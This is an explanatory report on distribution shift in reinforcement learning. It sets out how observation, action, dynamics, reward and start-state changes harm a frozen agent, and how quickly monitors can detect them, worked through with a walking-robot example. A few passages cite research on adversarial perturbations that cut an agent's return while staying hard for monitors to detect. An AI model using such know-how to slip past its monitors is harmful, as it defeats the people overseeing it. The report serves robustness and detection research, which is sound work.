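# Which kinds of environment change endanger a trained agent

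## A trained agent and the places where its environment can change

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play games, drive cars, manage power grids and control walking robots. Much of the training takes place in simulators because real falls and crashes are expensive. The trained agent is then used in a different environment, which never matches the training environment exactly. The ground may be slicker, a sensor may drift, a motor may wear out, or the owner may want something slightly different from what the training rewarded.

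Some of these differences ruin an agent while others hardly matter, and they range from obvious in the data within a second to almost undetectable. Both the harm and the visibility depend a good deal on where the change enters the loop between agent and environment. This matters in practice because, as *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) points out, a trained agent returns an action in every situation, including situations that differ entirely from its training. The basic design includes no mechanism for stopping the agent in such cases.

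### One step of a walking robot

A four-legged robot's task of crossing a yard is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another and a rule for rewards. The state covers everything that matters physically, including the position of the body, the angle and speed of each joint, the ground under each foot and the load on the robot's back. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

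The robot's computer has no direct access to the state. It receives an observation, made up of joint readings, a tilt reading and a camera image. (With observations added, the model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.) The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, and an action is a set of torques for the joints. Suppose the reward is 1 point for every ten centimetres of progress and minus 50 for a fall. One crossing, from the gate to the far wall or to a fall, is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return:

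$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps after the first counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Training searches for the network parameters that give the highest expected return. Once the engineers copy the network onto the real robot and switch learning off, the policy is frozen.

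Someone sets the robot down at the gate. In a single step, its sensors produce an observation, the network issues a command, the motors carry it out, physics determines the outcome, and the outcome has some value to the owner. A change can enter at any of these points. The owner may set the robot down on a slope. The sensors may have ordinary faults. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions blurred cameras, sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate, and a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. A worn gearbox may deliver four fifths of the commanded torque. The yard may freeze over. The owner may also come to prefer a quiet robot to a fast one because a baby is sleeping.

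These changes cause harm in different ways. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, note that a false observation does not change the real situation, so it affects the future only if it changes the policy's action. A tilt sensor that is off by two degrees for an instant has no effect if the network would have issued the same torques anyway. Altered dynamics change the next state directly, and even one altered step carries over into the rest of the episode. If a foot slips on ice, for example, the body's position has changed regardless of what the network does next.

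### The same step as a product of probabilities

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, put this sequence into a formula. They start from the joint probability of the five things that occur in one step: a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r. The chain rule of probability splits any such joint distribution into a product. Two assumptions then shorten it. Given the state and the action, the observation has no further influence on the next state, and given state, action and next state, it has none on the reward either. What remains is

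$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

where the bar means "given". In words, from left to right:

- how likely the robot is to begin in a particular state
- what its sensors report in that state
- which action comes out of the network
- where the world goes after that action
- what the result is worth

In this scheme, a distributional shift is a difference in the joint distribution caused by a change in at least one of the five mechanisms behind these factors.

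Two of the factors are easy to misread. The first, p(s), is a separate source of change only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from the dynamics of the previous step. If ice sends the robot into a ditch it never visited in training, the ditch is a consequence of changed dynamics, not a second change. Wibowo and colleagues reserve the third factor, p(a|s,o), for how a given policy runs on its hardware, rather than for everything to do with actions. Their examples are quantization (rounding the network's numbers to fewer bits), pruning and numerical precision. They don't count learning as a shift. A broken motor counts as a change in the dynamics, because it acts on the command after the network has issued it.

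An agent can encounter unfamiliar data without a shift in its environment. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule, so the observations keep changing while the mechanism stays the same. If the obstacles start moving two cells per step, the dynamics have changed.

### Where the classifications disagree

Other researchers divide the loop differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing how well agents withstand disturbances, uses three "disruptors": one for what the agent observes, one for the actions it sends out, and one for the environment, including both the dynamics and the reward function. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change the observations but not the dynamics, from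 semantic anomalies, which change the dynamics.

The second pair of terms comes from work on classifiers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines a sensory anomaly as an input that looks different while the categories stay the same, and a semantic anomaly as an input from a new category. Reinforcement learning has no category labels, so Nasvytis and colleagues used "semantic" for changes in the transition rule instead. The word fits somewhat awkwardly, since gravity has little to do with meaning, but *DEEDEE* (2025), another paper on detection, keeps the distinction and gives wind and gravity as its semantic examples.

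Applied to the walking robot, the definitions give these results:

| Change | Wibowo and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Nasvytis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the tilt sensor | observation | observation | sensory |
| Objects in the yard have a new colour | starting state | environment | sensory |
| Random error added to motor commands | dynamics | action | semantic |
| Ice on the ground | dynamics | environment | semantic |
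| Robot starts further from the wall | starting state | environment | no class |
| Owner values quiet over speed | reward | environment | no class |

The disagreement over motor noise is mostly about what a stands for. If a is the command that leaves the network, noise added afterwards changes what follows from a given command, so p(s′|s,a) changes. If a is what the motors do, p(s′|s,a) stays the same and the fault lies between the command and the motors. Schott and colleagues use terms that fit both readings, saying that an attacker *perturbs* an action and thereby *alters* the transition function.

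Changes in appearance are harder to classify. Wibowo and colleagues count colours and textures that stay fixed for an episode as part of the starting state, and moving lights or video backgrounds as part of the dynamics. Only a change in the camera counts as an observation change. In its discussion of self-driving cars, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead assigns weather and lighting to the observation function, road surfaces to the transitions, and the car's location to the starting state. The choice of scheme affects what the literature appears to have covered. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues classify tests an observation change under their scheme, although one varies background colours and another varies lighting and textures. Under the survey's scheme, the same list would include tests of observation changes.

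Researchers differ on how to classify changes in reward. Schott and colleagues leave reward out because an agent uses the reward function only in training. That is true of the reward signal, but a frozen policy will keep acting as the old reward trained it to, even after its owner's wishes have changed. Gu and colleagues classify errors in the reward the agent receives as observation changes, and changes in the reward function itself as environment changes. Only the second kind can matter for a frozen policy, because it no longer learns from any reward signal.

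The rest of this report uses five kinds of change, which depart from the formula in two places. An *observation change* shows the agent the same underlying situation differently, whether through noise, bias, missing readings, a moved camera or a new appearance. New paint in the yard belongs here because it leaves the walking problem unchanged. An *action change* alters, delays or blocks a command, or gives it a new meaning, before it takes effect. It gets its own class because a technician would look for the fault in the actuators or the wiring rather than the ground. A *dynamics change* makes the same state and action lead to different next states. A *reward change* alters how much the same behaviour is worth to the people the agent serves. The fifth kind is a change in the starting situation, such as a new starting place or layout. Rounding the network's numbers changes the agent rather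 than its environment, so it isn't included.

A single event can cause more than one kind of change. Nasvytis and colleagues describe a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice disturbs the camera images (an observation change) and makes the road slippery (a dynamics change). Delays are also hard to classify. Late sensor readings count here as an observation change and late commands as an action change, but a late reading depends on an earlier state, so it does not strictly fit p(o|s) unless the state includes some recent history.

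### When the change comes, and whether the agent still learns

Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes between training and deployment, changes during operation, and combinations of the two. The same mechanism can change in either way. For example, a robot may first meet ice when it leaves the laboratory, or the yard may freeze while the robot is crossing it. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) gives the example of a wheeled robot whose load has a fixed mass throughout an episode, while the friction of the terrain varies within it.

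The timing of a change affects how well a monitor can detect it. If the change happens during operation, the monitor can compare data from before and after it on the same machine. If the change happened between training and deployment, the monitor can compare new data only with the training data, and a real robot will differ a little from its simulator even when nothing is wrong.

Whether the agent still learns is a separate question, though the two are often linked. Wibowo and colleagues' class for mid-operation changes assumes that learning continues, so it has no obvious place for a robot that has stopped learning and whose motor fails during operation. That case is the main concern here. Gu and colleagues run one kind of test with the disturbance present in both training and testing, and another with it present only in testing. Only the second exposes a frozen policy to a disturbance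 that was absent from its training.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen. Its policy may take the whole history of observations as input, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this allows it to adapt. For example, a network with memory could shorten the robot's stride after three slips, if training had produced that response.

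### Measuring harm

Harm is, in the first instance, lost return. If the frozen policy earns 200 points per crossing in normal conditions and 150 on ice, the harm is 50 points, or 25%. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines a "generalisation gap" the same way, as return under training conditions minus return under test conditions, and identifies two problems with it. A policy that acts at random will probably show a gap of zero because it already performs badly in training. The gap also means little if the two sets of conditions use different scales for return. A loss figure therefore needs the absolute return beside it. If the reward changes, both returns have to be calculated with the new reward, and the fair comparison is with a policy trained for it.

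Wibowo and colleagues propose a measure called "immediate shift impact" for changes that happen during operation. They rescale performance to a 0-to-1 scale, then subtract the last measurement before the change from the first one after it, taken before the agent has learned from the new conditions. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives −0.3. The measure suits sudden faults but is poorly suited to gradual changes, such as a gearbox wearing out over a month.

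The return also doesn't capture every kind of harm. Hodge and colleagues define safety-critical uses as those where a failure can harm people, the environment or finances. Our robot's reward has no term for flowerbeds, so the robot loses no reward if it skids through one at full speed. Such damage counts as harm wherever a study measures it.

### Measuring detectability

Detectability is how quickly and reliably a monitor can tell changed conditions from normal ones at a fixed rate of false alarms. It depends on what the monitor can observe. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case with only two positions, left and right. At first the agent starts 70% of its episodes on the left, and the camera is accurate. Later it starts only 30% of them there, and the camera swaps the two sides. The image shows the agent starting on the left 70% of the time in both cases, even though two mechanisms have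 changed. A monitor can detect the change only once the agent moves, because its movements then appear mirrored.

Most monitors compute a score at each moment, with higher values for stranger data. Researchers usually summarize how well such a score works with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of changed cases caught against the share of normal cases wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

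Suppose a monitor predicts the robot's tilt and scores each minute of walking by its largest prediction error, in degrees. Four normal minutes score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four minutes on ice score 4, 5, 7 and 9. The icy minute scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen possible pairs of an icy and a normal minute (the exceptions pair the 4 and the 5 with the 6), so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Even with an AUROC this high, someone has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. At 6.5 degrees the monitor raises no false alarms but misses half of the icy minutes. At 3.5 degrees it catches all of them but also flags one normal minute in four, which on a robot in constant use means fifteen false alarms an hour.

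Nasvytis and colleagues also object that AUROC doesn't specify when to raise the alarm, so they report detection time as well. This is the number of steps until an alarm, with the threshold set so that false alarms occur in 1% of unchanged episodes. If the alarm never sounds, the detection time is recorded as the full episode length, so an average close to that length means the detector mostly missed the change.

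AUROC figures from different papers are not always comparable. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, because they treat unusually low scores as suspicious too. A detector with an AUROC of 0.3 is therefore reported as 0.7, and no detector can score below chance. Scores can also drift over an episode when nothing is wrong, so a detector may only be telling late steps from early ones. To correct for this, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares each changed run with an unchanged run at the same time steps. One detector with a high raw AUROC dropped to 0.539 in this comparison.

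## Why harm and ease of detection are different quantities

A change in the environment alters some of the probabilities in the one-step product. Harm and detectability both follow from these altered probabilities but weight them differently. Harm depends on how much each outcome that has become more or less likely affects the return, while detectability depends on how unusual the new outcomes would have been before the change. Their separate formulas explain how a robot can lose all its return to a change that a monitor barely detects.

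### The loss when the world or the reward changes

Write V(s) for the value of a state, meaning the expected return if the robot starts there and its frozen policy runs on. The value splits into the reward for the present step and the discounted value of the next state, an equation named after Richard Bellman. In the old environment it reads

$$V_{old}(s)=\mathbb{E}_a\Big[r_{old}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_{old}(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{old}(s')\Big]$$

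and the new environment has the same equation with new rewards and probabilities. Now subtract the old equation from the new one, and add and subtract the term in which new probabilities multiply old values. With Δr and Δp for the changes in reward and in next-state probability, this gives

$$V_{new}(s)-V_{old}(s)=\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\Delta r+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Delta p\,V_{old}(s')\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim new}\big[V_{new}(s')-V_{old}(s')\big]$$

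The last term is the difference we started with, one step later, in a state the robot reaches under the new conditions. Substituting the whole expression for it again and again adds one more bracket each time, with one more factor of γ. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so the change in expected return J is

$$J_{new}-J_{old}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{new}}\Big[\Delta r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Delta p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{old}(s')\Big]$$

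Here d_new is the distribution of states and actions that the robot visits after the change, with later visits discounted. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* prove the identity. It is an exact form of the simulation lemma, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces to Kearns and Singh (2002). Kearns and Singh asked how wrong a predicted return can be when it comes from an imperfect model of the world, and a deployed agent's training environment is such a model.

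The dynamics part of the formula multiplies how often the robot visits a situation, how much the probabilities there have changed, and how much the possible outcomes differ in value. Only differences in value matter because the old and new probabilities both sum to one, so the entries of Δp sum to zero. If ice makes a foot slide ten centimetres but leaves the robot just as well placed, the loss is zero however often it happens. Ice in a corner that the robot never enters also causes no loss.

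If only the reward changes, the frozen policy keeps visiting the same states, and the loss is the average Δr times 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a new noise penalty of 0.1 points per step lowers the return by 10 points. This loss compares the old policy's return before and after the change, whereas a fair comparison would be with a policy trained for the new reward. If only the starting situation changes, the change in return is the sum, over all starting states, of the change in each state's probability times its value. This sum lacks the factor 1/(1−γ) because an episode starts only once.

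*Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) states a mirror-image version of the identity, which takes the visits from one environment and the values from the other. An engineer can therefore use the visits recorded in training, but then needs the values in the changed environment. Both versions need a quantity from the changed environment, so training data alone can't give the exact loss.

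### The loss when only the observations change

A biased tilt sensor leaves the physics and the reward as they were, so Δr and Δp are both zero. What changes is the action the robot takes in a given state. The network still maps observations to actions by the same rule, but each state now produces different observations. Averaging over them gives an effective policy:

$$\pi_{new}(a\mid s)=\sum_{o}p_{new}(o\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid o)$$

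An observation change therefore amounts to running a different policy in an unchanged world. (For a network with memory, s has to include the contents of the memory.) The tool for comparing two policies in one world is the performance difference lemma, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* credits to Kakade and Langford (2002):

$$J_{new}-J_{old}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{new}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{new}}\big[A_{old}(s,a)\big]$$

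The advantage A_old(s,a) is the return from taking action a once in state s and then following the old policy, minus the return from following the old policy throughout. It is negative for a mistake and zero for an action as good as the usual one. Suppose the biased sensor changes the torques in 5% of steps, and each wrong torque lowers the return by 0.4 points on average. The mean advantage is then −0.02 per step, and at γ = 0.99 the total loss is 2 points.

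Either lemma can describe an action change, depending on whether a stands for the command or the movement, and the loss is the same in both cases. In a log of commands, the change appears as a change in dynamics. For example, after someone swaps two cables, the log shows "left" followed by a move to the right.

### How fast the evidence builds up

Imagine a monitor that is told the exact probabilities of everything it records, both under normal conditions and after the change. For each new piece of data it computes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and adds this to a running total. Data that are more likely after the change push the total up. Once the change has happened, the average gain per step is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between new and old data:

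$$D=\sum_x p_{new}(x)\,\ln\frac{p_{new}(x)}{p_{old}(x)}$$

Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Abraham Wald's one-sided sequential test raises the alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α), which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at α or below. Since the total climbs by D per step on average, the test takes about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}\ \text{steps}$$

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that any test certain to catch the change eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D readings on average, where α is the limit on the probability of a false alarm and D is the average evidence per reading, in nats. The result holds for any α, provided that successive readings are independent. For a sensor with normally distributed noise, D is half the square of the bias, with the bias measured in standard deviations of the noise. A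 tilt sensor with one degree of noise and a two-degree bias gives 2 nats per reading, so about three readings are enough at α = 0.01. If the bias is a tenth of a degree, the wait is about 920 readings.

A robot's successive states depend on each other. *Beyond boundaries* describes how Lai extended the classical bound on delay to dependent data in 1998, and Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, apply it to Markov decision processes. The evidence per step is then

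$$I=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim new}\Big[\sum_{s'}p_{new}(s'\mid s,a)\,\ln\frac{p_{new}(s'\mid s,a)}{p_{old}(s'\mid s,a)}\Big]$$

Like the simulation lemma, the formula for I averages over what the robot visits after the change and contains the old and new next-state probabilities. But it doesn't contain V, so the value of an outcome doesn't affect how fast the evidence arrives. Russo and Proutiere also object to the common practice of judging how noticeable a disturbance is by its size. A small disturbance can stand out in a process that is normally very regular, while natural variation may hide a large one.

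The only factor that harm and detectability share is how often the agent visits the changed states. A robot that stays out of the icy corner neither falls there nor gathers evidence about it. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats the information rate as dependent on both the policy and the change. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) defines the best policy for detection as the one that exposes a change soonest. Training an agent to maximize return will not usually produce that policy.

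### Twenty steps along a ledge

Suppose the robot has to walk 20 steps along a ledge. It earns 10 points for reaching the end and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. There is no discounting. In normal conditions the chance of a fall is 0.001 per step, so the robot finishes with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. The expected return is

$$0.980\times10-0.020\times100\approx7.8$$

Then frost raises the chance of a fall to 0.02 per step. The robot finishes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and the expected return drops to

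$$0.668\times10-0.332\times100\approx-26.6$$

The loss is 34.4 points. Leaving the robot in its shed would now be better, although two out of three crossings still look perfect.

Multiplying the simulation lemma's three factors gives the same figure. (With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, a plain sum over steps replaces the average and its 1/(1−γ).) On the frosty ledge, the robot takes an average of 16.6 steps per attempt, since some attempts end early. The chance of a fall has risen by 0.019 at each step. The stake, the difference between still standing and having fallen, is about 109 points under the old conditions. The product is 16.6 × 0.019 × 109 ≈ 34.4.

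Now take a monitor that records only whether each step ended in a fall. The divergence is

$$0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.001}+0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.999}\approx0.041\ \text{nats per step}$$

With α = 0.01, the alarm threshold is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. At 0.041 nats per step, reaching it takes about 112 steps. That is nearly seven attempts, in which the robot falls about twice and scores about 230 points less than under normal conditions.

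Detection takes this long because the running total rises only when the robot falls, which is what the monitor is meant to prevent. Each fall adds 3.0, while each safe step subtracts 0.019 because safe steps are slightly less likely on frost. One fall isn't enough to reach the threshold of 4.6. Two are enough if the robot has taken no more than 72 safe steps since the test began; otherwise, the total can't reach the threshold until a third fall. Because the total jumps past the threshold, the actual average detection time is between 112 and 185 steps.

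Next, suppose there is no frost, but someone replaces a green indicator light beside the ledge with a red one. The robot's camera records the light, but its policy doesn't use it. If a glitch used to make the light look red in one reading out of 10,000, a light that is always red yields ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, per reading. The first reading is enough for an alarm. The effective policy hasn't changed, so every advantage in the performance difference lemma averages to zero and the loss is zero.

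Changing what a fall costs, or what a finished crossing is worth, separates the two quantities further:

| Change | Lost return per attempt | Divergence per step | Ideal test at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, a fall costs 100 | 34.4 | 0.041 | about 112 steps |
| Frost, a fall costs 1 (soft grass below) | 3.4 | 0.041 | about 112 steps |
| Indicator light turns red | 0 | 9.2 | 1 step |
| Owner no longer needs the crossing (finishing is worth 0) | 9.8 | 0 | never |

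With soft grass below, the harm is a tenth as large, but the data are identical. In the last row, only the owner's wishes have changed. The robot walks exactly as before, so a monitor that tracks only sensors and commands gets no evidence of the change. It would need access to the rewards. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* accordingly finds rewards useful for detection only when the reward changes and the transitions don't.

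An observation change can also be both harmful and invisible. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) presents a one-step task in which altered observations cut the expected return from 1 to 1/6 without changing the overall distribution of observations.

### How optimistic the 112 steps are

The ideal test assumes that the frost was there when monitoring began. If the frost can come at any time, the false-alarm guarantee must also cover a long period without frost. For this case, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimum delay of the same form, but with α as the rate of false alarms per step. A procedure called CUSUM approaches this minimum. A rate of 0.01 would mean a false alarm every hundred steps, or about every fifth crossing. Allowing only one false alarm per million steps raises the delay on the ledge to about 340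 steps. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) instead fixes the chance of a false alarm over a monitoring period, and its lower bound on the delay grows with the logarithm of the period's length.

The test also needs the new fall rate in advance, which nobody knows before the frost arrives. Real detectors have to estimate or learn what changed data look like, and they can be much slower than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) calculates that a monitor would need at least about 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to notice that a language model had begun to make things up. The best learned detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total.

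The monitor could detect the frost sooner with better data, since a record of falls is about the poorest it could have. Foot sensors that register small slides would show the frost long before the second fall, and a thermometer might show it before the first step.

### Can one quantity stand in for the other?

A very small divergence does limit the harm. Pinsker's inequality, which *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) uses for comparing policies, bounds the share of probability that has moved between outcomes (the total variation distance) by √(D/2). Lobel and Parr, in turn, derive the largest loss that a given share can cause. With rewards between 0 and 1, unchanged by the shift, and a share δ moving in every state, the loss is at most

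$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

At γ = 0.99 the highest possible return is 100. Guaranteeing a loss below 10 requires δ to stay under about 0.0011, which Pinsker's inequality ensures only if the divergence is below 2.5 millionths of a nat per step. An ideal test at α = 0.01 would need about 1.8 million steps to detect a change of that size. So a few thousand steps without an alarm are far too few to prove the conditions safe, at least by this argument. Nor does a large divergence guarantee a loss, since the red light has a huge divergence and does not reduce the return.

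Studies outside reinforcement learning also find that harm and ease of detection differ in real data. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tests a tumour classifier on images from two outside sites. Both sets of images differed greatly from the original site's, but the classifier lost substantial accuracy on only one. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, counts seven changes as benign because accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 percentage points, the limit it allows for chance with 1,280 test cases. For those seven, it scores a detector on how reliably it avoids raising an alarm.

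### What the formulas leave out

The simulation lemma is exact for a change of any size, but only because it uses the visits from after the change, which already include every knock-on effect. Using the visits from training instead gives an approximation. On the ledge, this approximation puts the loss at 41 points instead of 34.4, because it counts steps that the robot never takes after a fall. But if a slip leaves the robot on worse footing, where it slips again, the training visits understate the loss.

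Suppose a change moves 1% of the probability at each step. If these errors simply added up, the old and new distributions would no longer overlap after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr track the probability that the two distributions still share and show that at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, remains, so up to 63% can be elsewhere. Their worst case has one state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and another that gives none. A leak of 1% per step from the first state to the second halves the return at γ = 0.99.

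The lemma also doesn't show where control breaks down. For example, a robot's tilt might grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step without correction, while its motors at full strength take off 0.7 times the tilt. The net factor is then 0.5, so every wobble halves at each step. At half strength the factor is 0.85, and wobbles die out more slowly. At a quarter of full strength it is 1.025, so even the smallest wobble grows until the robot falls. The threshold is at about 29% of full strength. Below it the robot loses nearly all its return, while over most of the range above it the loss is close to zero, even though the probabilities of the next tilt change gradually throughout. Extending a straight line from losses measured under mild wear would therefore miss the threshold. The lemma can't be used to predict it either, because falls enter the lemma only through visits that someone has to observe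 or simulate first.

Finally, both lemmas omit harm outside the reward, such as an injury to someone walking below the ledge. The same identity would give the change in this harm if r measured injuries or broken windows and V were the expected damage from each state onward. But someone has to list and measure those damages, and usually the only such list anyone has written down is the reward that trained the policy.

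## Changes in what the agent observes

A change in what the agent observes does harm only by changing the commands the agent sends. Those commands move its body, and its sensors then measure the result. Because this loop repeats many times a second, some errors average out while others build up.

### Noise, bias and drift in a small loop

The wobbling robot of the previous section can correct only the tilt it *measures*. With x for the true tilt, e for the sensor's error, and the same growth factor (1.2) and full motor strength (0.7) as before,

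$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t-0.7\,(x_t+e_t)=0.5\,x_t-0.7\,e_t$$

If the sensor reads one degree too high for a single step, the motors push the robot 0.7 degrees too far. The loop then halves the error at every step, so four steps later it is under a twentieth of a degree. Independent noise adds a new error at every step. If the noise has a standard deviation of one degree, the robot keeps swaying, but successive pushes partly cancel, so the sway has a standard deviation of only 0.81 degrees.

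A constant bias pushes the same way at every step, so its leftover effects add up to 0.7 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), or 1.4 times the bias. A sensor that always shows two degrees too much therefore makes the robot lean 2.8 degrees the other way. Feedback amplifies the error and also makes it harder to detect, because the average reading moves only to −2.8 + 2 = −0.8 degrees. The earlier estimate that about three readings would expose such a bias doesn't apply to the walking robot, because it assumed that the true tilt stays fixed.

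Errors that are correlated over time fall in between. If each error keeps 90% of the previous one, the sway is 1.31 degrees, compared with 0.81 degrees for independent errors of the same size.

The usual remedy for noise is to average several readings. Averaging four readings with independent errors of one degree reduces the error to half a degree, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias, so a two-degree bias stays at two degrees. It also helps little when errors persist. If 90% of each error carries over to the next reading, averaging four readings only reduces the error from 1 degree to 0.94. Averaging also adds delay, since the older readings describe an older tilt.

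A policy that needs speeds may have to compute them by subtracting successive positions, which amplifies independent noise but cancels any constant offset. If each position has one millimetre of independent noise and the readings come fifty times a second, the computed speed has noise of about 71 millimetres per second. The same sensor fault can therefore be trivial for one policy and serious for another, depending on what each computes from the readings.

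All this assumes a linear loop, in which a large error behaves like a small one scaled up. But real motors have limits, and if the robot leans too far, its weight is no longer over its feet.

### Offsets and drift in robot experiments

Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, trained a robot hand in simulation to cap a bottle or push the plunger into a syringe while holding both parts. A camera system estimates where the parts are, and they added noise to these estimates during training, with a standard deviation of one centimetre. In simulated tests with three centimetres of noise, performance stayed above 60%. They then added a constant offset to the noise, as a badly calibrated camera would. With the larger offsets, the policy did worse on the syringe task than one that had no vision and worked only from its finger joints.

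Why doesn't training with noise protect against an offset? The clearest account comes from Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*. The policies there learned by imitating human demonstrations instead of from a reward, but they face the same feedback loop. A simulated arm has to pick up a can, and training blurs the can's measured position. The network has a second cue, because the human demonstrators steered towards the can, so the arm's own position carries information about where the can is. The trained network combines the two cues, and the weight on the measured position is

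$$\alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

where s² is the variance of the noise and V the error variance of the estimate from the arm's position. For diffusion policies (networks that produce an action by refining random noise step by step) the arm's position was good to about 7 millimetres. With 12 millimetres of noise in training, α comes to about 0.25. If the measured position shifts by 10 millimetres, the aim shifts by only 2.5.

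This protection holds only while the arm is where a human demonstrator would have put it. When the policy controls the arm, it moves the arm slightly towards the wrong spot. The policy then treats the arm's new position as evidence for that spot, and its next command moves the arm further towards it. Malili tested this with a persistent offset of 10 millimetres. In all 15 policies that allowed a clear test, the final aim moved by more than α predicts, and in 8 of them it moved at least 80% as far as in a policy trained without noise.

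A monitor with the same data would do no better than the agent. Until the gripper touches something, a 10-millimetre offset produces exactly the same inputs as a can standing 10 millimetres from its actual position. That difference is small compared with the normal variation in this task, where the can's starting position varies by 71 millimetres in one direction and 100 in the other.

Drift has caused falls on a real robot. In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) taught a humanoid a 43-second festival dance. The robot estimates its position on the floor from its own movements, and the estimate slowly drifts. Policies trained with independent noise followed the drifting estimate sideways and fell during long phases on one leg. Shehata then trained a version with drifting errors. In simulation it scored lower than its predecessor (35.4 against 40.3) and strayed more than half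 a metre from its reference position, because it had learned to give the position estimate little weight. On the real floor, it was the first version to keep dancing without a safety rope. This result comes from one robot and one dance. Starting with the same version, Shehata also checked and repaired the controller's configuration files, which had caused earlier falls, so the drift training may not account for all of the improvement.

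Real sensors routinely produce bias drift, correlated noise and dropouts, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which recommends simulating all three and giving the policy a short history of observations. A history helps less when the errors are correlated, as expected from the arithmetic above. In another of Malili's tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg, policies trained with independent noise kept 19% of their normal sensitivity to the measured position when given one frame and 49% when given four. With correlated noise, the increase was smaller, from 27% to 41%.

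Correlated noise can also ruin learning. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents from scratch with such noise, and the return of a simulated running robot fell from 8,920 to −42. But the more strongly correlated noise was also larger, so correlation may not be the only cause. The result also may not apply to a frozen policy that meets such noise for the first time.

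### Missing readings

A missing reading must be replaced with a number before the input enters the network. Mittag and colleagues simulate failed sensors by setting their readings to zero. For a tilt sensor, zero is a valid reading that means "upright". If the small loop's sensor fails this way while the robot is leaning by one degree, the motors do nothing, and the lean grows to 1.4 degrees in two steps and 2.5 degrees in five.

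Repeating the last valid reading works better at first, and the robot is almost upright after two steps. But the motors keep correcting for a tilt that is gone, so after five steps the robot leans 2.7 degrees the other way. The best substitute is a predicted reading. The robot could calculate from the last tilt and its own commands that one degree has become a half and then a quarter, and correct accordingly.

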